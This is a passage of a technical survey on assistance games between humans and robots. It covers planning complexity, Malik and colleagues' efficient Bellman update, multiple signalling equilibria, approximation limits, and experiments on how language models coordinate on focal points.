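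Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000) that planning for such a team over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. A problem is NEXP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. No algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time. This is proven, whereas most claims that a problem is hard rest on conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

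Planning over many steps is difficult because there are so many possible policies. A policy must give an action for every history the player might see. With two actions and two possible observations per step, five steps produce 31 histories and 2³¹ policies, or about two billion, for each player. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories, so known general algorithms take doubly exponential time.

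Assistance games avoid this because the only private information is the human's goal, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this property to turn the game into a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator, following Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis's method from control theory.

The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not the goal. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives the human a *decision rule*, which tells her what to do for each goal she might have. In a kitchen, it might tell the robot to slice bread and tell the human to chop spinach if she wants salad and wait if she wants soup. The human follows the rule for her actual goal, and the coordinator learns about the goal from what she does.

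This is a POMDP with a small hidden state. It has |S| · |Θ| possible values, where |S| is the number of world states and |Θ| is the number of goals. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track everything each player might have privately seen, and the number of possibilities would grow at every step.

Planning is still difficult because the number of instructions grows quickly. With |Aᴴ| human actions and |Θ| goals, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| decision rules, so the coordinator has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| instructions to choose from at each step. With three actions for each player and six goals, that is 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 instructions. With ten actions each and ten goals, it is 10¹¹. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so a program couldn't write down even one complete decision rule.

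The reduction also depends on both players seeing the whole world. If each sees only part of it, their private information grows over time and the coordinator no longer makes the problem easier. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) points out that such games are computationally equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, so finding the optimal pair is NEXP-hard again. In practice, a person and a software assistant often have access to different files and screens.

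### How hard a single planner's problem is

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) sets out the complexity of planning problems with a limited number of steps. If the planner sees the full state, the problem is in P, meaning it can be solved in polynomial time. If the planner sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete. In a general POMDP, where the planner has partial information about the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

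PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP. Researchers strongly suspect that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. The best known algorithms take exponential time, which is still exponentially faster than the doubly exponential time of the general team problem.

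The results assume that the problem description lists every probability and reward in tables, and that a plan for 100 steps counts as 100 symbols rather than as the three digits of "100". Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether a POMDP has a policy above a given value, even with discounting. This matters less if an approximate answer is acceptable, because with a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first hundred steps can change the total discounted reward by at most 0.6% of its largest possible size.

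If the robot knew the goal, the pair could plan like one agent that sees everything, and the problem would be in P. The difficulty must therefore come from the robot not knowing the goal.

### Whether assistance games are that hard

The coordinator reduction lets one solve an assistance game by solving a POMDP, so it gives an upper bound on the difficulty of assistance games. It doesn't prove that they are PSPACE-complete, because one can also write an easy problem as a POMDP. To prove that assistance games are hard, one has to show that an algorithm for them would solve some other problem already known to be hard.

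Fern and colleagues proved a similar result, that the assistant's problem in their model is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a predictable effect. Their proof starts from a logical formula whose variables alternate between "for all" and "there exists". The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", that must all hold. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. It works like a game in which an opponent sets the "for all" variables and a player who wants the formula to hold sets the others.

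Fern and colleagues make the person's hidden goal one of the formula's clauses, chosen at random. The person sets the "for all" variables at random, the assistant sets the rest, and they earn 1 if the chosen clause is true. The assistant can guarantee success only if it can make every clause true whatever the person does, which is possible exactly when the formula is true.

This proof applies to the robot's best response to a human with a fixed policy. It doesn't apply to the optimal policy pair, because a human who could choose her own actions wouldn't set the variables at random. She would set them to make her clause true or to tell the robot which clause she had.

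The hardness proof for hidden-model problems doesn't carry over to assistance games either. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, studied how to protect the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird, when four experts each have a different model of how the population will respond. The manager sees the state of the population but not which model is right, much as the robot sees the world but not the goal. Chadès and colleagues proved that such problems are also PSPACE-complete. But the hidden model there affects what happens after each action, so the manager learns by watching the results. In an assistance game, the goal affects only the reward, which the robot can't use as evidence, so the robot learns only from what the human chooses to do.

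A small change to Fern and colleagues' construction does give a proof for assistance games, with a human who is free to choose:

- Her goal is again one of the clauses, drawn at random and known only to her.
- The variables receive their values one at a time, where both players can see them. A coin flip sets each "for all" variable, and the robot sets the others.
- After each variable, she can either wait or claim. A claim ends the game. It earns 1 if the latest variable made her clause true and 0 if it didn't.

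If the formula is true, the robot can make every clause true however the coins land, so the human can always claim her point. Conversely, suppose some pair of policies is certain to earn the point. Until she claims it, the robot only sees her wait, so its variable settings can't depend on which clause she has. Those settings must therefore make every clause true for every sequence of coin flips, which means the formula is true. An algorithm that could tell whether the best pair of policies earns 1 could also decide whether any formula of this kind is true, so the assistance game is PSPACE-hard.

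It is also no harder than that, even though the coordinator's list of instructions is exponentially long. A program never has to store the whole list. It can write down one decision rule at a time, with one entry per goal, and explore the possible histories branch by branch, keeping only the current branch and a running total in memory. It has to guess the right rule at each point, but a theorem by Walter Savitch shows that a systematic search can replace the guesses and still use only polynomial memory. With a visible world and a limited number of steps, finding the value of the optimal pair is therefore PSPACE-complete, just like solving a POMDP.

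These are contrived worst cases. Fern and colleagues call their own examples "quite pathological" because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late. In the adapted game, too, her only signal ends the interaction. A person making soup gives much better evidence much earlier. However, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that even a game with one exchange can be hard if it has many goals and actions.

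### Working out the human's reply instead of searching for it

The coordinator does not need to choose among an enormous number of decision rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this choice in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that the human knows the goal, so if she also knows what the robot will do after each of her actions, she can calculate which action is best.

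The method searches over the robot's *conditional plans*, each of which consists of an action to take now and a further plan for each thing the human might do next. For instance, the robot might start with meat, then add bread if the human makes bread, or tomatoes if the human makes tomatoes.

In the dry-grass game the robot has only four such plans. The table shows her best walk in reply to each plan, with the pair's total reward in brackets:

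| Robot's plan | If the grass is open, she takes | If it is off limits, she takes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortcut only if she takes the grass | grass (1) | pavement (0) | ½ |
| shortcut only if she takes the pavement | pavement (1) | either (−1) | 0 |
| shortcut whatever she does | either (1) | pavement (−1) | 0 |
| pavement whatever she does | either (0) | pavement (0) | 0 |

The first plan is the best. The planner uses the robot's belief only at the end, when it averages over the two goals to compare the plans, so it found this plan without calculating what the robot would believe after her walk.

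For longer games, the planner works backward from the last step. For each plan σ it stores a value α for every combination of world state and goal. If σ begins with action aᴿ and continues with plan v(aᴴ) after the human's action aᴴ, the update is

α_σ(s, θ) = r(s; θ) + γ max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the reward depends only on the state and the goal. The maximum is the human's reply. The planner discards plans that aren't the best choice at any belief, and at the first step it takes the plan with the highest value averaged over the robot's starting belief.

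The saving comes from treating the goals separately. With three human actions and six goals, the coordinator would otherwise compare 729 decision rules for each robot plan. But the best rule consists of the best action for each goal, so finding it takes only 6 × 3 = 18 calculations. Malik and colleagues proved that this method still finds the optimal policy pair and reduces the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

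Fisac and colleagues couldn't separate the goals in this way because their robot decides what to do after updating its belief, and that update depends on what the human would have done under every goal. Malik and colleagues fix the robot's replies first, so the human's best action under one goal no longer depends on her behaviour under the others. This removes the circular dependence and the problem of settling on a bad solution. The backward code in the grass game solves Fisac and colleagues' equations, but in Malik and colleagues' method it is just one of the plans that score 0.

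### Noisy humans and committed robots

Malik and colleagues also extended the method to a human who makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum over her actions with an average, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. This works with any model, such as the Boltzmann model, in which her choices depend on the values of her actions, where those values account for how the robot will respond later.

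The proof of optimality relies on the maximum, however, and with a noisy human the difference between committing and deciding later can matter. Suppose a Boltzmann human with β = 1 has a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth −2. She picks the bad one about 5% of the time, and the pair earns 0.86 on average. If the robot limits the damage after a mistake, so that the bad action is worth −1, she makes the mistake 12% of the time because less is at stake, and the average falls to 0.76.

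A robot that could commit to a plan would therefore do better to let her mistakes have bad consequences. Fisac and colleagues' robot would never do this, since it always picks the best action at its current belief. Malik and colleagues' algorithm wouldn't find the harsher plan either, because it discards any continuation that does worse than another in every situation. This hardly seems a defect in a household robot, but it means that "optimal" has a clear meaning for this method only when the human is rational, or when the definition also requires the robot to act sensibly after a mistake.

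Both approaches require a lot from the human. In Fisac and colleagues' approach, the human has to estimate the robot's belief and foresee how that belief will change, and in Malik and colleagues' approach, the human has to know the robot's plan.

### How much faster it is

Malik and colleagues compared their update with the standard one in another simulated kitchen. Each player can prepare one unit of an ingredient per turn or do nothing, and the pair earns 1 for making the recipe the human wants. With two ingredients, exact planning took:

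| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 s |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. Adding a recipe multiplied the standard method's time by almost 90 and the new method's by about 1.5. Extra ingredients slowed both methods more, because they give both players more actions. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

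The same idea speeds up approximate planners. One such planner, point-based value iteration, saves work by planning for only a sample of possible beliefs. Given an hour and five ingredients, the ordinary version found a plan worth 0, while the modified version reached the maximum value with five, six and seven.

Another approximate method, POMCP, simulates possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones. It works well with many states but poorly with many actions, so it is badly suited to the coordinator's long list of instructions. With four recipes and four ingredients, POMCP reached an average value of 0.43 after 30,000 simulations, and the modified version of POMCP reached 0.63. FV-POMCP, a variant designed for teams, reached 0.51. These averages vary between runs, with spreads of 0.12 to 0.22, so this comparison is less convincing than the exact timings. The gap was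 clearer with six or seven ingredients, where only the modified version solved the game.

Malik and colleagues found the same pattern in a game about a Mars rover that doesn't know which rocks its operator values. If the rover could move more than one step per turn, both unmodified methods ran out of memory almost immediately. The modified method solved a version with two steps per turn for each player within two hours. This is progress, but the map was small, a five-by-five grid with four rocks.

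### What still grows exponentially

The modified update removes the exponential dependence on the number of goals, but not the dependence on the number of steps, because the number of conditional plans still grows rapidly with each step. If the robot has two actions and the human has three, the robot has 2 plans with one step left. With two steps left, it chooses one of its 2 actions and then one of the 2 plans for each of the human's three possible actions, which gives 2 × 2³ = 16 plans. With three steps left, it has 2 × 16³ = 8,192 plans, and with four it has 2 × 8,192³, or about 10¹².

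The number of plans grows much faster in the coordinator's version. With six goals, it has 729 × 2 = 1,458 instructions, and therefore about 4.5 × 10¹² plans with only two steps left. The new method doesn't reach a comparable number until four steps. Discarding inferior plans along the way keeps the actual numbers far lower in many games, but the PSPACE-hardness proof implies that no such technique can work in every game unless P = PSPACE.

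A planner can also exploit the fact that only the goal is hidden, by keeping a separate, smaller set of beliefs for each visible state. In the finch problem, similarly, only the model is hidden. For a version with 81 visible states and two possible models, Chadès and colleagues reported that this technique cut exact planning over four steps from 704 seconds to 0.59 seconds. Malik and colleagues point out that one could combine it with their own method.

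### What the optimal pair does in the kitchen

The faster method made it possible to study optimal behaviour in games that could not be solved before. In the three-ingredient kitchen, the optimal pair always made the right recipe, while the literal pair failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes.

In one example, a sandwich needs one unit of meat and two of bread, while soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat in either case. A literal human who wants soup picks at random among the useful ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich picks meat or bread. Since the recipes overlap, the robot is often still unsure after her first move. In the optimal solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich.

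Bread would also have been useful, but waiting is an especially strong sign that the human wants a sandwich. If the pair has two turns, they can prepare four units. Soup needs all four, so a human who wants soup can't make it if she waits even once, while a sandwich needs only three. Waiting is a strong sign even to a robot that expects occasional mistakes, because someone who wanted soup might carelessly start with bread but would have much more to lose by doing nothing.

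In a task with three ingredients and four recipes, Malik and colleagues also varied how the simulated human behaved and what the robot had learned to expect. When she taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, whether or not she made Boltzmann mistakes. When she acted literally, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she made such mistakes. These figures are averages over robots with different models of her, including wrong ones, so they suggest that teaching helps even when the robot's model isn't quite right. A follow-up with ten kinds of simulated human, some of which tended to wait too often, gave similar results. The paper's only evidence from real people is a pilot with 12 participants.

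### Solvers since 2018

Later work has mostly changed the problem instead of solving it faster. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac wrote in 2026 that planning over the robot's beliefs was still intractable while a robot is running, and they turned to games in which one action can reveal the goal. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues handled far larger games by training the assistant with a fixed model of the human, but this approach gives up the search for a joint optimum.

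Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have polynomial-time algorithms with a proven guarantee for a different kind of repetition, in which the human and assistant play the same single exchange over and over and the human's goal may change each time. The players learn each other's habits, but what the assistant infers about her goal in one round may not be true in the next, so neither player has to plan how a belief will develop. Even in this setting, the guarantee is about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the methods of Malik and colleagues and of Laidlaw and colleagues work well in practice, and they describe designing learning algorithms that provably play assistance games optimally as an open problem.

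## Several possible codes and the difficulty of finding the best one

Even a game with a single exchange can be hard, because the human and the robot need to use the same code. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, the human presses a blue or a red button, and the robot then picks up a blue or a red object. To get the blue object, she presses blue if she expects the robot to match the colours and red if she expects it to swap them. Under either code she gets the object she wants every time, and neither player gains by switching codes alone.

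There is also an equilibrium with no code. If the human presses buttons at random, the robot has no reason to pay attention to them, and if the robot ignores the buttons, she has no reason to press them carefully. With both objects equally likely, she then gets the one she wants half the time.

Fisac and colleagues note that matching the colours feels more natural, but their equations give it no advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave games with several optimal policy pairs to future work. In the button game, the players only need to agree on a code, but in other games some codes are better than others, so two players can agree on a bad one.

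### Asking for staples by making paperclips

In the paperclip game described earlier, the best code is the obvious one: two staples ask for 90 staples, two paperclips ask for 90 paperclips, and one of each asks for 50 of each. Now suppose that the robot swaps the first two. It makes 90 paperclips when the human makes two staples, and 90 staples when she makes two paperclips. Her choice is then between these totals:

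| She makes | The robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 paperclips | 2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 staples | 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ |

She does best to make two paperclips when θ is below 39/88 (about 0.443), one of each up to 49/88 (about 0.557), and two staples above that. If she cares only about staples (θ = 0), she makes two worthless paperclips and gets 90 staples. Making two staples instead would get her 90 worthless paperclips, for a total value of 2.

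The robot has no reason to change either. When it sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 49/88 and 1, with a mean of 0.778. Making 90 paperclips then earns 70.1 on average, while 90 staples would earn 19.9. The inverted code is therefore an equilibrium, and its expected total is

2 ∫ from 49/88 to 1 of (2 + 88θ) dθ + 51 × 10/88 ≈ 62.489 + 5.795 ≈ 68.28

The obvious code earns 69.27. The inverted code even does worse than the literal pair, which earns 69 without being in equilibrium.

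The robot can assign its three replies to her three actions in six ways without using a reply twice. By the same calculation, all six are equilibria:

| After two staples | After one of each | After two paperclips | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 69.27 |
| 50 of each | 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 69.03 |
| 90 staples | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 69.03 |
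| 50 of each | 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 68.53 |
| 90 paperclips | 90 staples | 50 of each | 68.53 |
| 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples | 68.28 |

The differences are small because her two items are worth little next to the robot's 90 or 100. They lose much more if they disagree about the code. If the human uses the obvious code and the robot uses the inverted one, they earn only 24.8 on average. A robot that ignored her and always made 50 of each would give a total of about 51.5.

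### Why best responses can stop too early

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention iterated best response, in which the players take turns improving their policies, as one way to approximate a solution. The procedure stops when neither player can improve the result by changing policy alone. If it starts at the inverted code, it stays there, because a switch by only one player loses more than 40 points. Both players would have to switch at once to reach the obvious code.

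Real people pose a further problem because they adapt to the robot while it adapts to them. *NestRL* (2026) points out that in games with several codes, this mutual adjustment may oscillate or drift without settling. In the button example, suppose she matches colours while the robot swaps them, and each then switches to the code the other has just used. Now she swaps and the robot matches, and if they keep switching this way they never agree.

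A poor equilibrium doesn't need a perverse code. Suppose the human needs one of six tools, all equally likely, and has a red button and a blue one. The assistant can bring one of three trays:

- tray X, with tools 1, 2 and 3
- tray Y, with tools 4, 5 and 6
- tray Z, with tools 2, 3, 4 and 5

The pair earns 1 if the tray the robot brings contains the tool the human needs. The best code uses one button for X and the other for Y, and it always succeeds. In another code, red means Z and blue means X. The human presses red for tools 2 to 5 and blue for tools 1 and 6, and the pair succeeds five times out of six because X doesn't contain tool 6. Neither player can improve on this code by changing alone. The human can't get tool 6 whichever button she presses. If the robot brought Y for blue, the pair would gain tool 6 but lose tool 1, and if it brought anything other than Z for red, they would lose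 some of tools 2 to 5.

Finding *some* equilibrium is easy in games like this. Each best response is quick to compute, and each improvement satisfies at least one more goal, so there can be no more improvements than goals. But the resulting equilibrium may be very poor. With 20 tools, each on its own tray, and 20 buttons, ignoring the buttons would be an equilibrium that succeeds one time in 20, although the pair could succeed every time by using a different button for each tool.

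### How hard it is to find the best code

Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether two players who share a payoff and each move once can reach a given expected score. Their proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Chance picks a clause and one of its terms. One player sees only the variable in that term and declares it true or false. The other sees only the clause and picks a term. They earn 3 if the second player picks the same term as chance and the first player's declaration makes it true.

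The second player matches chance one time in three, so the best possible average is 1. To reach it, the first player needs a set of true-or-false values that satisfies every clause. An algorithm that found the best strategies would therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied, a standard NP-complete problem. Chu and Halpern add that, by essentially the same argument, no polynomial-time method can get within a fixed fraction of the best score unless P = NP.

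That isn't an assistance game, because both players have private information and neither sees the other's move. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that assistance games are easier, but only to a limited extent.

In a single exchange with N goals, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, the human has M_H^N policies and the assistant has M_A^(M_H), so the number of pairs is

M_H^N × M_A^(M_H)

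With 20 goals and ten actions each for the human and the assistant, there are 10²⁰ human policies and 10¹⁰ assistant policies, or 10³⁰ pairs. A planner doesn't have to search all the pairs. Once it has fixed the assistant's reply to each human action, it can find the human's best action for each goal by checking her ten options, much as in Malik and colleagues' method. It still has to search the 10¹⁰ assistant policies, and their number grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

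### Choosing replies with diminishing returns

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat an assistant policy as a set S of pairs, each made up of a human action and the assistant's reply to it. If her goal is θ, she picks the best pair in the set, so its value is

V_θ(S) = max over (a_H, a_A) in S of r(a_H, a_A; θ)

This function is *submodular*, which means that a new pair never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set. For a single goal, a new option that earns 0.9 adds 0.5 if her best existing option earns 0.4, but only 0.2 if it earns 0.7. Averaging over goals preserves this property. In the tool example, tray X serves three goals on its own but only one more once Z is available.

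Diminishing returns make a good approximation possible, but choosing the biggest gain at each step can still miss the best solution. This method would pick Z first, because Z serves four goals, and end up serving five of the six goals.

The paper's method first solves an easier problem. The algorithm spreads a weight of 1 over the possible replies to each human action instead of choosing one reply. In the simple case where every reward is 0 or 1, it credits each goal with the total weight of the action-reply pairs that would satisfy it, up to a maximum of 1. This score has no local maximum below its highest value, so the highest value is easy to find, and it is at least as high as the value of the best real policy.

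The algorithm then has to turn the weights back into a definite policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a method called swap rounding, but it is easier to see where the 63% comes from if the algorithm draws each reply independently, using the weights as probabilities. Take a goal with full credit, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be the weights of its satisfying replies under each human action. These add up to at least 1. The chance that every draw misses is

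(1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)… ≤ e^−(y₁ + y₂ + …) ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37

so the policy satisfies the goal with a probability of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A goal with less credit gets at least 63% of its credit. Rewards between 0 and 1 work too, because one can split them into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the reward reaches each level. On average, then, the policy earns at least 63% of what the best pair would earn.

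For example, the algorithm could give X and Y a weight of ½ each on both buttons, so that every tool gets full credit. If it then draws each button's tray independently, a given tray is missing from both buttons a quarter of the time, so the pair succeeds 75% of the time.

### Why 63% is the limit

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. The tool example is a case of *maximum coverage*, the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as many items as possible. The goals are the items, the trays are the sets, and the k buttons limit the pair to k trays. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some k sets cover every item from instances where no k sets cover more than slightly over 63% of them.

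An algorithm that guaranteed, say, 70% of the optimum could tell the two kinds of instance apart, because it would cover at least 70% of the items whenever full coverage is possible and could never reach 70% in the other kind. The result holds even when the human's actions affect the reward only as signals, so the difficulty comes entirely from deciding what the signals should mean.

For algorithms that learn by playing, the proof assumes that RP ≠ NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may sometimes answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes", but never "yes" when the correct answer is "no". Most researchers believe that RP and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

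These are worst-case limits, and a planner could try every policy in a small game. A guarantee of 63% can also be very weak. In the paperclip game it would ensure only about 43.8, and a robot that ignores what the human makes and always makes 50 of each does better.

### Learning a code by playing

So far, one planner has chosen both policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give a method for two separate players who repeat the exchange for T rounds, with a goal that may change from round to round. They measure success by *regret*, which here is

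(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair) − (total reward the players earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that would have done best on the whole sequence of goals. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

The human does most of the planning. After each round, she uses the goals so far to work out what a single planner would choose for both players, and follows her half of that plan. The assistant doesn't know the goals, so it can't repeat her calculation. It keeps a separate learning program for each action she might take, tries out replies, and shifts toward the ones that have recently earned more.

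This works only if she rarely changes her plan, because the assistant has to relearn some of its replies each time she does. Her planning algorithm seldom switches plans. The algorithm also reuses the same random numbers in every round when it turns weights into a policy, because fresh draws could change the policy even when the weights stay the same.

If she changes plan p times over T rounds, the assistant loses on the order of √(Tp) while it catches up. Her algorithm changes plan about √T times, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, so the total loss is of order √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). The average loss per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

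A code agreed in advance reduces regret to order √T, so halving the loss per round takes only four times as many rounds. Before play begins, the human and the assistant agree on a random string of actions that means "new plan" and on a way to spell out an assistant policy in human actions. With ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, the string takes eight actions and the policy takes another ten, so the human spends 18 rounds transmitting the plan. The assistant then follows it exactly. The chance that the human ever plays the string by accident is at most 1 in 10,000.

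No method can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. It is an open question whether players can reach that rate without first agreeing on a code. The faster method assumes they have already agreed on one, a small coordination problem that a designer could solve by printing the code in a manual.

### What the guarantee requires

The assistant's part is realistic, because it needs to know only its own actions and the reward it has just received, and a range of standard learning algorithms would work. The human's part is much less plausible. She has to know the reward for every combination of actions and goals, run a demanding optimisation algorithm, and stick to its plan even while the assistant is still making mistakes. Because she keeps to the plan and the assistant adapts to her, the two avoid endlessly adjusting to each other. A real user who saw the assistant misread her would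 probably try something else, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

The regret bound also needs many rounds to be useful. It multiplies T^(3/4) by a factor that equals 100 when both players have ten actions. Even without the remaining constants and logarithms, the bound is smaller than the largest possible total reward only after about 100 million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so actual learning could be much faster, but they report no experiments.

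The proof also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each goal after seeing how the players have behaved, the players can't always match the best fixed pair. Suppose a game has N goals and N − 1 signals, and the assistant has to name the goal. In every round, the players get at least one goal right at most half the time, and the adversary picks that goal. The best fixed pair would have been right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds, so the players score at least (N − 2)/(2N) less per round, or 0.45 less with 20 goals. By the same calculation, they score less than 63% of the best pair's score once there are five or more goals. Real users aren't adversaries, but their next request often depends on what the assistant has just done.

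The most important assumption is that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game does not. In the two-button case, a robot that never finds out whether it brought the right object can't tell the two codes apart, however long it plays. A rating after each round would solve this, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac warn that people's approval is an imperfect measure of what they want, because people tend to neglect a decision's later effects when they rate it.

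Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to a goal that stays the same over a long interaction, as when a person cooks with a robot, or to an assistant with private information of its own.

### Codes that stand out

People can often coordinate without practice. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that they choose options that stand out, which he called *focal points*. In a standard example, two people win a prize if they separately name the same number between 1 and 100. All 100 numbers would work equally well, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to take focal points into account to work well with people.

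A robot built on a language model might share people's sense of what stands out, since it learned from their writing. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 28 questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with about 50 participants. Their score was the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of possible answers. When told to coordinate, a group of open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-oss, kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

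These scores measure how well people match other people and models match other models, so high scores for both don't guarantee that a person and a model would match. On the Nottingham questions, the models favoured options in the middle, while people used a wider range of cues. More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss, which often ended its longer arguments by choosing whatever came first in a shuffled list. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised them to human level or above.

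Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models on a game much closer to the two buttons. One player sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or leave it off. The other sees only the light and guesses the animal, for a shared reward of 10 if the guess is right and −10 if it is wrong. The first player can also pay 5 to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal, which guarantees a net reward of 5. (Either player can also give up for a small reward.)

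Let p be the probability that the two players use the same code. Signalling with the light earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, which exceeds 5 only if p is above ¾. Strangers have no reason to be that confident, so they should remove the wall. Most pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, but it still used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2 took the light to mean "dog" and called this the natural convention.

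Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. It turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Among later models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues then added a written rule against signalling codes that had an equivalent alternative. With this rule, the models consistently removed the wall and earned 5. The rule did harm in games where partners could have built up a code as they played, because the models kept choosing the safe option.

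The rule builds on earlier work with agents that learn by trial and error. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a training method that discourages arbitrary codes, and later work describes it as randomly relabelling the game for each agent during training. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gives an example in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if their choices match. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The strangers should choose the tenth, because it is the only one they can both single out. If they each chose at random among the other nine, they would average 1/9.

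This principle would reject the inverted paperclip code only because it earns less. Neither the inverted code nor the obvious one is arbitrary in this sense, because both stay the same when paperclips and staples are swapped throughout the game. For the buttons, the result depends on what counts as a label. If the robot treats the colours of the buttons and the objects as unrelated labels, relabelling makes both codes useless, although a person would see at once which button goes with which object.

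*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that removing arbitrary codes doesn't settle what players should coordinate on, and proposes using what both players are attending to as a further cue. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) found that other-play can itself leave several incompatible solutions, so it needs a rule for breaking ties. Another option is to learn a code from many partners. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), agents that communicated by sketching were easier for strangers to understand if they had been trained in larger populations.

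### Staying close to ordinary meaning

A more systematic approach is to start from what signals usually mean and depart from it only when that helps. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, developed this idea for language. A speaker has a meaning in mind and chooses an utterance, and a listener guesses the meaning. Both earn 1 if the guess is right, and the speaker may also pay a cost for the utterance. Each player i then maximises

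ũᵢ = uᵢ − λᵢ · D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected reward, πᵢ is the player's policy, and τᵢ is the *default semantics*, which describes how people usually produce or interpret each utterance. D_KL is the relative entropy between the policy and that default, and the weight λᵢ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the default.

The buttons show what the penalty does. Suppose that by default both players match the colours 60% of the time, and that the penalty applies separately to each choice. The solution then has each player choose an option in proportion to

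(default probability) × exp(chance of success / λ)

With λ = 0.5, both players match colours 87% of the time, and no other solution exists. With λ = 0.2, they match colours more than 99% of the time, but the swapped code is a solution again. A strong pull toward the default eliminates the swapped code but causes more mistakes under the natural one.

Jacob and colleagues compute policies with an algorithm called piKL-Hedge, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past policies. They prove that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalised game. In such an equilibrium, neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy. This is weaker than the equilibrium used so far, and it doesn't imply that the players have found the best code.

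Jacob and colleagues tested the model on several kinds of human language use. It correctly predicts that "some" usually means "not all", and that a long, unusual phrase such as "I got the car to start" suggests that something unusual happened. They say that standard models of step-by-step reasoning between speaker and listener need substantial changes to predict the second effect.

The numerical tests used people's graded judgments in four small reference games, and a collection of 948 games in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three:

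| Model | Correlation with human judgments | Colours identified correctly (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| literal listener | 73.6% | 83.3% |
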